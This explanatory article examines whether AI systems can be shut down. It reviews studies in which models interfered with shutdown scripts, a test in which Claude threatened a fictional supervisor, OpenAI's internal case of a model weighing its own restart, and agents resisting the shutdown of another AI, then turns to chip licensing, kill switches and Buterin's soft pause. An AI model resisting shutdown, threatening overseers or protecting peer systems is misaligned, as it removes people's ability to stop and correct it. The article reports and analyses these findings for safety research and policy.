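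Two Beijing groups reported similar behaviour in DeepSeek's models in autumn 2026. Fangcun AI ran a maths exercise of the same kind on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model interfered with its shutdown in 39% of tests when it was only warned. When it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 2.56% of tests, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek, and it cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested.

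DeepSeek paid for the other assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which states that the fee didn't depend on the results and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto them. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that, in the assessment's tests without added guardrails, the model interfered with its shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases.

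A few words in the instructions can therefore change the result greatly. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, took this as a sign in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) that the models were confused about what their users wanted. They reran a version of Palisade's test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything short of immediate acceptance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of trials when the shutdown warning came unannounced and in 84% when the instructions had told it in advance to comply. It complied in all 1,000 trials once the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths.

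They then tried to provoke a survival drive by telling the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. It still complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their trials under the clarified instructions. When the shutdown came after the maths was finished, all three models always accepted it, even under the original wording. A model that strongly valued its own existence should have resisted deletion more than interruption and kept resisting after its work was done.

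Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was also confused about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This question appeared in a third of the failures in the original version and in 89% of the failures that occurred despite advance instructions to comply.

A model with a perfect score in 1,000 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about three in 1,000, which would matter if it ran millions of times a day. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim their wording would work elsewhere. They conclude that this test is too sensitive to wording to reveal much about self-preservation, and that it points to a risk of accidents.

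Palisade replied that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", according to NDTV Profit's *Why Are Top AI Models Resisting Shutdown Command* (2025). Some models had also resisted shutdown under its clearer instructions, and resistance was more common when the researchers told a model that it would never run again. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer instructions and found them less effective than its own, which may account for part of the disagreement. Palisade's preferred explanation was that reinforcement learning had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions, not that the models had a survival drive.

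Both groups thus attribute most of the resistance to shutdown to the task the model was given, but they differ over how reassuring that is. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one critic objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. A member of the team answered that a model that gets its goals from its instructions can also follow an instruction to put shutdown first. In this view, the dangerous case is a model with a lasting goal of its own that no instruction overrides. The maths tests can't detect such a goal, because every model in them has a task from its user.

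In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude 4 threatened a fictional supervisor after finding out that the supervisor planned to shut it down. Most of the models Anthropic tested still made such threats when they were given no explicit goal and the scenario described a replacement with the same aims. In their reasoning, the models sometimes appealed directly to self-preservation and sometimes expressed doubts about the replacement or the supervisor. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

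The psychologist Peter Marshall thinks the language of survival is misleading when applied to AI models. As summarised in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*, he argues that a rabbit running from a fox and a model interfering with its shutdown look alike only from outside, because the rabbit's body has to rebuild itself constantly to go on existing and a model does nothing of the kind. This is a good reason not to attribute an animal's motives to a model, but the interference is just as much of a problem for whoever is trying to shut the model down.

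### Orders that a model can check

Most of these tests involve a warning that a shutdown is coming, but an operator in an emergency would give an order. The model might reasonably doubt that the order was genuine, because attackers can hide false instructions in the files and web pages an agent reads (prompt injection). *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) separated this doubt from unwillingness to stop by giving models a tool that checked whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature.

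Researchers inserted a shutdown request partway through 150 recorded programming tasks and sessions. They tested seven models, using six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. If an unfinished task were enough to make a model resist shutdown, these rates would be much higher.

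The team also ran a smaller test without the signature check and another in which it planted false shutdown requests in the data that models were reading. The models were not supposed to stop for these false requests. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without check | Stopped on a planted request, without check |
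|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks very obedient in the other columns, but the last column shows that anyone who could insert a line of text into its files could usually stop its work. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a planted request, but it also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones when it had no way to check them. When it could check, it obeyed all the genuine requests. Signed orders therefore look like an inexpensive improvement for a company that needs its agents to stop on command.

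In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the order was genuine, so doubt about who sent it can't explain them. Some responses gave priority to the task or said that it was nearly finished. When Kimi was told to stop because its budget was running out, it treated the message as a reason to hurry. These responses fit Palisade's explanation better than a survival drive, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

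DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored at most 8.5% of the checkable orders, compared with the 40% that Concordia found in the same model line. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither figure shows how often the model resists shutdown in general. Biyani and colleagues also measured only how models responded once a request arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

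OpenAI has disclosed a case that occurred during its own internal work, not in a test. A model working as a researcher's assistant read a staff conversation and learned that its instance would be shut down for a system update. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), it considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It left handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, which it used to complete the move to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not regard the behaviour as misaligned, but said that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

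In a separate experiment, researchers from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford told AI agents to switch off another system. Actualno's *ИИ иска право на самозащита* reports that the agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, and did so more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final. Kahn (2026) had described similar findings in April in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A drive to finish the task is a poor explanation for this behaviour, because the shutdown was itself the task, and self-preservation doesn't explain it because the agents' own existence wasn't at stake. They may have been repeating what people write about loyalty and killing, or applying a trained reluctance to destroy data. The behaviour matters to companies that use AI to supervise AI. OpenAI, for example, already lets a monitoring model stop an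 experiment in serious cases, which works only if that model does so.

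## Can an off switch be built into chips and data centres?

A stolen copy of a model still needs chips and electricity to run, even where its maker cannot reach it, so whoever controls the chips or the electricity can stop it.

### Cutting power and cables

Hall reports that if a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough to stop a model. Cutting the power stops computation almost at once, but the model's weights stay on the disks, and anyone who has the disks can start the model again. If only the network connection is cut, the servers keep computing. An agent running on them can no longer send a payment or reach a model in another building, but a training run inside the building can continue.

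Engineers design data centres to survive power cuts. Batteries take over immediately and generators follow, often with enough fuel for a day or more, so a site might keep running for hours after the power company disconnected it. A quick shutdown requires someone inside the building, who can cut the power in seconds by opening the breakers or pressing the emergency power-off button, if there is one.

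Finding the machines can take much longer. Vermeer told Hall that existing security tools could isolate or contain a system as long as defenders know where it is running. A cloud company can look up which machines an account rents, but containing a model spread over several sites requires people at each one. Vermeer thinks local action could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far. For worst cases, he has explored a far more speculative response, "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system and would themselves need an off switch.

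### Chips that need a licence

The licensing scheme from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) would make it unnecessary to send anyone to the site. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), every high-performance AI chip for data centres would contain a security module, a protected component that can block the rest of the chip. With ordinary digital signatures, the licence would work like this:

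1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and stores a public key in the module. The module can use this key to check a signature but not to create one.
2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for that chip with an expiry date, and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret.
3. The module checks the signature and the date. It also checks that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) and other software are valid and up to date.
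4. If everything passes, the chip runs until the licence expires. If anything fails, the module blocks the chip.

The scheme is fail-closed, so the licensing body can stop a chip by withholding the next licence. But a lapsed licence stops everything on the chip, including harmless work such as weather forecasting, because the module can't distinguish a rogue agent from other software. A milder design could slow an unlicensed chip instead of blocking it, leaving enough capacity to save work but too little to run a large model at a useful speed.

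CNAS envisaged using chip licences to enforce export controls first and international agreements on AI later. A regulator could refuse to renew a chip's licence if the owner had acquired the chip illegally or refused a legally required check.

Much of the technology exists. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised apps, that Google remotely checks whether the chips in its data centres have been compromised, and that some commercial hardware already runs on a licence. These versions are generally not designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. It suggested starting with firmware updates for exported chips, then making chips "tamper-evident", so that interference leaves permanent marks that an inspector can find, and only later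 trying to make them tamper-proof.

Other researchers have since proposed controls that do more than turn a chip on or off. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms that manufacturers could add to AI chips to support international governance. The hardware could enforce whatever rules the parties agreed on, and the parties could change those rules later without replacing the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes one possible rule, a limit on how many AI chips an owner can link together. A chip under that limit could still do small jobs but could not join a cluster large enough to train the most advanced models.

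*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a version of the simple licence that is meant to be harder to remove. The same researchers had earlier proposed a firmware switch that would use security hardware already in chips. That kind would be the quickest to deploy, but a sophisticated physical attack could target a single weak point. The newer design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which separately checks for current authorisation. It would require future generations of chips.

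By late 2026, Nvidia had put into wide use a way to track its chips, but no way to stop them. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, a service that became generally available in May and covers more than 100,000 of the company's processors. A program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations, a cryptographic check also confirms that the hardware is genuine. The program can only read data, so Nvidia cannot use it to turn a chip off.

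### How long should permission last?

Expiring licences delay a stop in the same way as Control Room's stored approvals, but for much longer. If each licence lasts seven days and chips renew at different times, a chip runs for another 3.5 days on average after officials decide to stop it.

This delay matters less for a large training run than for a finished model. Training ties thousands of chips together, and they usually have to wait for one another. If 10,000 chips renew weekly licences at evenly spaced times, one licence expires about every minute, since a week has 10,080 minutes. The run would start to falter almost immediately, and its operator would have to keep restarting it on fewer chips. A trained model may need only eight chips to answer requests, and all eight might have renewed that morning, so the model could keep running for almost a week.

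Nitzberg's keep-alive signal would let the authorities stop any chip within a minute by withholding the signal, but any chip that lost contact with them for that long would also halt.

Early renewal protects chips from outages but makes them slower to stop. If a licence lasts for a time *V* and the chip renews it at regular intervals of *R*, each chip has between *V* − *R* and *V* left to run when officials stop issuing licences, with an average of *V* − *R*/2. An outage shorter than *V* − *R* stops no chips. With a seven-day licence renewed every day, a chip can keep running for six days without contact, but it will also run for at least six days after officials decide to stop it.

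| Licence lasts | Chip renews | Average run after a decision to stop | Longest run | Chips that a one-hour outage halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Every minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | All |
| 1 day | Every day | 12 hours | 1 day | About 4% |
| 1 day | Every hour | 23.5 hours | 1 day | None |
| 7 days | Every 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | About 0.6% |
| 7 days | Every day | 6.5 days | 7 days | None |

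No choice of *V* and *R* avoids this, because no licence arrives whether a renewal is refused or the connection is broken, and the chip can't tell which has happened. Direct stop orders, which could also speed up Control Room, would reach connected chips in seconds. But an attacker who forged a stop order could halt chips immediately, whereas with licences alone the attacker would have to block renewals until the existing licences ran out.

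The interval also determines whether people can take part in each renewal. For a million chips, a one-minute signal requires nearly 17,000 signatures a second, so a computer has to sign automatically with a key that is always online. Weekly licences require fewer than two a second on average. Officials could approve these in batches and keep the key offline the rest of the time. This approach suits schemes such as the weekly signatures proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

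### What licensing would miss

Chips already in use have no such module, and nobody can add one. A firmware update could use some of their existing security features to enforce a basic licence, but the owner would have to install it. A cloud company might install it to keep its supplier happy, but a smuggler has no reason to. Since running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, people could keep running copied models on older chips long after new chips had licences.

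The protection a chip needs also depends on who owns it. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper-evidence helps against an owner who wants to cheat secretly, provided inspectors visit. It does little against a government that has seized the chips and doesn't need to hide its tampering. That government would also have time, money and all the chips it needed to practise its attacks.

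A stolen signing key would be worse than one compromised chip, because the thief could issue valid licences for any chip that trusted the key. Threshold approval reduces this risk, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions designs in which several parties must agree before a chip may run. But the more signatures are required, the fewer parties it takes to stop everyone's chips by refusing or going offline. Among three parties, any one can do this if all three must sign, but it takes two if only two signatures are required.

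Manufacturers outside the scheme are a harder problem. CNAS argued in 2024 that a small number of allied countries contained the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, so only a few governments would have to coordinate. But Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, reports that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. An American licensing scheme would not cover any of these chips, though the figure doesn't measure how much computing power they provide.

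The former congressman fears that new requirements will also drive other customers away. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. CNAS predicts the opposite for chips. It argues that if a chip could enforce the terms of its own export licence, Washington could relax broader controls and American firms could sell to more customers. Who is right depends on whether foreign buyers would accept a chip that another country can turn off. Those buyers have more choice than they had in 2024 because Huawei has grown.

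### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, whose chips would be the main target of any such rule, rejected the idea in August 2025. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a report that the company was under pressure both from some American lawmakers, who wanted the government to have a way into the chips, and from Chinese officials, who alleged that one already existed. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, answered both in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that the company's processors do not have kill switches and should not.

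Reber's main argument is that a built-in kill switch is a security risk. Good practice layers safeguards so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and a kill switch creates such a weakness. Hackers who found it could disable hardware that hospitals, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems depend on.

He compares the idea to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could obtain a copy of the key and decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and the government's access made users trust it less.

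The comparison with Clipper is weaker on privacy than on trust. Clipper existed so that officials could read people's messages, whereas a licence only controls whether the chip may run and reveals nothing about the work on it. CNAS had answered the privacy objection in advance, saying its scheme needs neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure "back doors". But a foreign buyer of a licensed chip would have to trust the US government with a key, as a foreign buyer of Clipper did in 1993. That would be uncomfortable even for a buyer who knew all about the switch, because they still couldn't remove it.

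Proposals for licensing also cover less than Reber's examples suggest. CNAS would apply it mainly to specialised data-centre chips, so the processor inside a hospital scanner would not need a licence, but hospital software running on licensed chips in the cloud would still be affected. Spreading security blocks across a chip removes the single weak point in the hardware, and threshold approval does the same for the signing key. All the chips would still rely on the same authorities for renewal, however, so that part of the objection stands. Longer licences would make an attack on the renewal service less damaging, but the chips would also take longer to stop when a shutdown was needed.

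Reber also compares a kill switch to a remote control for the parking brake that a car dealer keeps in case he decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. He accepts optional features that the user controls, such as remotely wiping a lost phone. This assumes that the owner is the right person to decide, which makes sense for a lost phone. But AI kill switches are proposed for situations where the owner is the problem or has lost control, and a switch that only the owner can operate is no use in either.

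### The Chip Security Act

Congress has moved towards tracking chips and away from shutting them down. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, initially planned a bill that would require regulators to write rules for both tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from booting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Congress. The bill would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study stronger measures, including methods to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and then to require any mechanism it judged appropriate. According to the report that Slashdot quotes, this left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

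A location check relies on the time a signal takes to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A slow reply reveals much less about the chip's location, because a busy network can delay messages even from nearby. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

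A chip that fails this check keeps running, and the failure is reported. A kill switch would use some of the same parts, including a way to prove the chip's identity and regular contact with a server, but the chip would run only if the server's reply allowed it. This overlap helps explain why a bill about smuggling led to an argument about kill switches.

Even location checks have met resistance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that they would make systems that use the chips more vulnerable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that Nvidia had called software-based location checks technically feasible and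 that prototypes already worked on its H100 chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him much the same in private but never put it in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no start date.

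None of these replies is about remote shutdown, which the bill's sponsors had by then disclaimed. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to advance the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with a clause stating that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (a geofence would disable a chip outside a permitted area). The section also doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks. The department could accept regular on-site audits or statements from a reliable company instead of electronic tracking.

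The clause prevents the Act from being read as an order to require kill switches, but it does not ban such a requirement. The same text lets the department add "enhanced" mechanisms after a further study and leaves its other export powers intact. A later administration that wanted remote shutdown might try to use either, and would probably have to defend the attempt in court.

The Act is not yet law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to join the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Her unnamed sources said the Act and two related bills had changed little. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

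Huizenga's text would not apply to chips in the United States, so it would provide no new way to stop an American company's model at home. Abroad, it would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. That record could make it easier to find the right building before cutting its power. But a position accurate to 20 miles only narrows the search to a city, and TecnoAndroid points out that a chip's location doesn't reveal which customer is renting it.

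## What has Vitalik Buterin proposed?

Withholding a chip's licence, as CNAS proposed, would give one regulator or manufacturer the power to shut down other people's computers. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has suggested two designs that would divide this power. One is a soft pause, a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI. The other would split a model's weights between countries so that no single organisation held them all. He would rather not rely on a shutdown at all, and ranks the soft pause behind better defences and legal liability.

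### Defence and liability first

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. He thinks the pursuit of profit won't produce enough of the technologies that reduce the harm caused by other technologies. He called his approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation and other words. By March 2026 he had committed about $40 million to research on secure hardware and systems, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*.

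Better defences would help a kill switch work. If a rogue agent can't break into other people's computers, it stays on machines that its operator can reach.

In January 2025 Buterin returned to the subject in *d/acc: one year later*, asking what to do if dangerous AI might arrive within a few years. His first answer was to make people liable for the harm their AI systems cause, starting with users. Bitcoinist quotes him as saying this would put "strong pressure" on people to build AI in the right way, meaning as tools that carry out a person's intentions instead of pursuing aims of their own. He would also hold deployers and developers liable, as long as the legal burden didn't crush open innovation.

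He ranks liability first because it is "a very general-purpose approach that avoids overfit". A law written around one danger may miss the next, but lawmakers can write a liability rule without predicting how the harm will happen. Liability also requires no central authority with a switch. A company that expects to pay for damage its agent causes has a reason to build its own switch and use it early, which would partly correct the incentive problem that Vermeer described to Hall.

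To the objection that many users are too small to pay for a catastrophe, Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer isn't, so developers would still have to offer products that don't expose their customers to ruinous claims. This is a fair answer for ordinary accidents, but the damage from very large ones can exceed what even a big company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would lose money by spending $2 billion to remove the risk, even though everyone else would gain far more than that. Buterin also acknowledges that liability is hard to apply to open-source models and powerful militaries.

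### How the soft pause would work

Buterin offered the soft pause for use if liability proved inadequate, as BitDegree's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Global Limits to Halt Superintelligent AI Danger* reports. It would cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years, according to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*, to give people time to prepare. His most detailed version builds on chip licensing:

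1. Manufacturers fit industrial AI chips with a secure module that can check signatures from three international bodies. Consumer devices are exempt.
2. Once a week, each body signs a permission that names the week but no particular chip.
3. Every chip downloads the same three signatures, checks them and runs until the week ends.
4. If one body refuses to sign, no chip gets a complete set, and all of them stop when the current permission expires.

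Since all the chips share the same permission, the three bodies need to produce only three signatures a week, whether there are a thousand chips or a hundred million. All the chips would also stop at the same time, at most a week after a refusal.

The shared permission is meant to prevent exemptions. A government could not keep its own military's chips running while everyone else's stopped, and no signer could shut down only a rival's data centres. A legal order is much easier to target selectively, as in June, when Washington singled out two models from one company.

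Even with shared signatures, the three bodies could secretly sign a permission and give it only to a favoured data centre. The permission would work on any chip, but chips that never received it would stop. To prevent this, Buterin proposes that the module also require proof that the signatures have appeared on a public blockchain, where anyone can copy them.

Even if a pause treats every chip alike, a country with few AI chips gives up little by voting for it, and might do so to hold back countries with more.

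### What would keep running?

The pause is "soft" because it leaves out consumer hardware and any other hardware without the module. The size of the cut therefore depends on how much of the world's computing power has the module. If total AI computing power doubled every year, all new chips had the module and nobody retired the old ones, the old chips would still provide half the total after one year, 10% after about 3.3 years and 1% after about 6.6. Governments would have to require the module years before the emergency, when the case for it would be weakest.

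The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut in computing power also matters a great deal. A training run that takes one month with all of its owner's computing power would take ten months after a 90% cut, so the owner could finish it during a two-year pause. After a 99% cut, it would take more than eight years. In practice, the remaining power would be scattered across many small machines, which are hard to use together for training, so even a 90% cut would probably make a large run take more than ten times as long.

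Factories might also keep making chips during the pause. If the stock of computing power doubled each year, developers would have four times as much after a two-year pause as before it. Unless they had used the time to make AI safer, the pause could lead to a faster race than before.

The scheme also depends on signatures that nobody can forge. On 6 December 2026 Buterin warned that the signature system used by Ethereum's validators was "no longer comfortably safe" and that a nation-state might be able to break it, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says cryptography behind Ethereum's validators is 'no longer comfortably safe'* (2026). That system relies on elliptic curves, the mathematics behind many digital signatures. Buterin based his warning partly on rumours about unpublished discoveries, and he was writing about Ethereum rather than this scheme.

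However, AI chips that used similar signatures would face the same problem. A government able to forge them could keep its own chips running while everyone else's stopped. Requiring three signatures would help less if all three bodies used the same type, because an attacker who could break one could probably break the others. The bodies could use different types, and the module would need a secure way to change them during the chip's life. For Ethereum, Buterin favours moving to signatures based on hash functions, which don't depend on elliptic curves.

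### How many signatures should a chip need?

Buterin's three-of-three rule makes a pause easy to start in an emergency but also easy to start by mistake.

Suppose each body wrongly fails to sign in 1% of weeks, about once every two years, because of a technical fault, a dispute or a false alarm. The chance that all three sign in a given week is 0.99³, or about 97%. The chance that they all sign for 52 weeks in a row is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one false halt in a year is about 79%.

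Under a two-of-three rule, chips stop only if at least two bodies fail to sign in the same week. The probability of this in any given week is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which comes to about 1.5% over a year.

If each body has a 50% chance of wrongly signing during a real emergency, the halt fails under a three-of-three rule only if all three sign, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. Under a two-of-three rule, it fails if at least two sign, which has a probability of 50%.

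| Signatures needed | Chance of a false halt in a year | Chance that the halt fails in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.005% | 87.5% |
| Two of three | 1.5% | 50% |
| Three of three | 79% | 12.5% |

If all three bodies must sign, each could wrongly miss a signature only about once in 300 years for the yearly risk of a false halt to fall to 1%. No international organisation is likely to be that reliable. Governments and companies that had lost a week of computing to a technical fault would press for exemptions or a looser rule, and the scheme might not last long enough to be used in an emergency.

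These figures assume that the three bodies make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. They might share software, rely on the same intelligence reports or answer to allied governments. In the extreme case where they always err together, three signatures are equivalent to one, and every rule has a 41% chance of a false halt in a year and a 50% chance of failing in an emergency.

Even a little shared error makes false halts much more likely under the two-of-three rule. If about a tenth of each body's missed weeks come from a fault that affects all three, the yearly risk of a false halt rises from 1.5% to about 6%. Under three of three, shared faults reduce the number of false halts, because mistakes that would have fallen in different weeks fall in the same one. But they also make that rule less reliable in an emergency, because it relies on three separate bodies each having a chance to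 notice the danger.

A grace period might work better than dropping a signature. If each body still signed every week but its signature lasted for two, a false halt would require the same body to miss two weeks in a row. The chance of that is about 1.5% a year if missed weeks are independent. Any one body could still stop the chips in an emergency by refusing to sign until its last signature expired, which could take up to two weeks.

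The blogger Scott Alexander supports a similar idea with fewer parties. His Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a plan in which data-centre chips would eventually have software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. At the error rates above, this arrangement would have a 65% chance of causing a false halt in a year and would miss a real emergency 25% of the time. The two states would also be rivals, so one might deliberately halt the chips for strategic advantage. Buterin's three bodies would include at least one without military ties, which may make such a halt less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

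### Why Buterin distrusts a single leader

Buterin and Alexander disagree much more sharply about what to do if governments never agree on a pause. In November 2026 Alexander criticised a strategy he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under SURA, companies that fear AI will cause a catastrophe should stop building it even if their rivals continue, and employees who share the fear should quit. Alexander prefers a negotiated global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doesn't expect one, so he wants to preserve a fallback, Plan C.

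Buterin (2026) summarises Plan C in four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Safety-minded companies race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together. They use their lead to make one system safe, then release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

Plan C thus relies on the leading companies to stop themselves when they would lose the most by stopping. Buterin objects to it partly on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he says he learned from Alexander's essays. Alexander once praised logical argument as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, but a lead in AI helps whoever has it, whether or not they are right.

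According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), the plan could also defeat itself if several laboratories adopted it, because each might see the others' progress as a threat and speed up while claiming to protect the public. The article lists three premises that Buterin considers uncertain: that anyone can align a powerful system, that its capabilities can be separated from its safety properties, and that the leader can keep control of it under the pressure of a race.

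In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained how a small lead could turn into control by one actor. If every AI system grows exponentially at the same rate, a company that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the gap widens. For example, suppose each system improves at a rate proportional to the square of its present capability, with the leader starting at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0, in arbitrary units:

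| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

For most of this period the follower would have little reason to worry, and by the end it would be unable to respond. Real AI progress may not follow such a curve, and shortages of chips or electricity would flatten it. But if progress did follow the curve, the leader's promise to pause would give others very little assurance, because nobody could enforce it once the leader was far ahead.

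Buterin also doubts that the leader would share the benefits. He says the major laboratories' redistribution plans focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. He made a similar complaint about the cryptographic discoveries in December. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that they had found weaknesses but hadn't disclosed which systems were affected, and he wanted security that didn't depend on trusting "frontier AI labs or the NSA or whisperers", The Block reports.

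Alexander's main criticism of SURA is that it has no plan if the race continues. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an exceptionally good reason not to stop. He adds that the practical differences are smaller than they look, since Alexander also supports a global pause.

Alexander's criticism applies to the soft pause too. Buterin gives good reasons not to trust the leader with the only switch, but the leader and the main chip-making countries would have to accept a shared one. If they refused, the soft pause would never exist, and the race he fears would continue.

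### Splitting a model between countries

The last part of *Contra Scott on SURA* is about how Buterin would approach AI safety if he believed more strongly that superintelligence was coming and was more opposed to open-weight models. His idea of a "transparent sandbox", which fits that scenario, would physically divide a model's weights across jurisdictions. According to EconoTimes, this would make it harder for one organisation to control the complete set.

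EconoTimes gives no technical design, but the simplest would divide the model's layers between countries. A large language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which uses the results of the one before. Suppose three countries each host a third of the layers. The first country runs its layers on a request and sends the results to the second, which does the same and passes its results to the third. The third country's layers produce one token (a word or part of a word), which goes back to the first country because the model needs it to work out the next token.

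Any of the three could stop the model by disconnecting its own machines, because the other two would be left with an incomplete set of weights, however many chips they had. This could be called a natural kill switch, since the stop follows from how the system is built and needs no separate shutdown command. EconoTimes doesn't report Buterin using that phrase for the sandbox, and its account is about preventing control by one organisation, not emergency shutdown.

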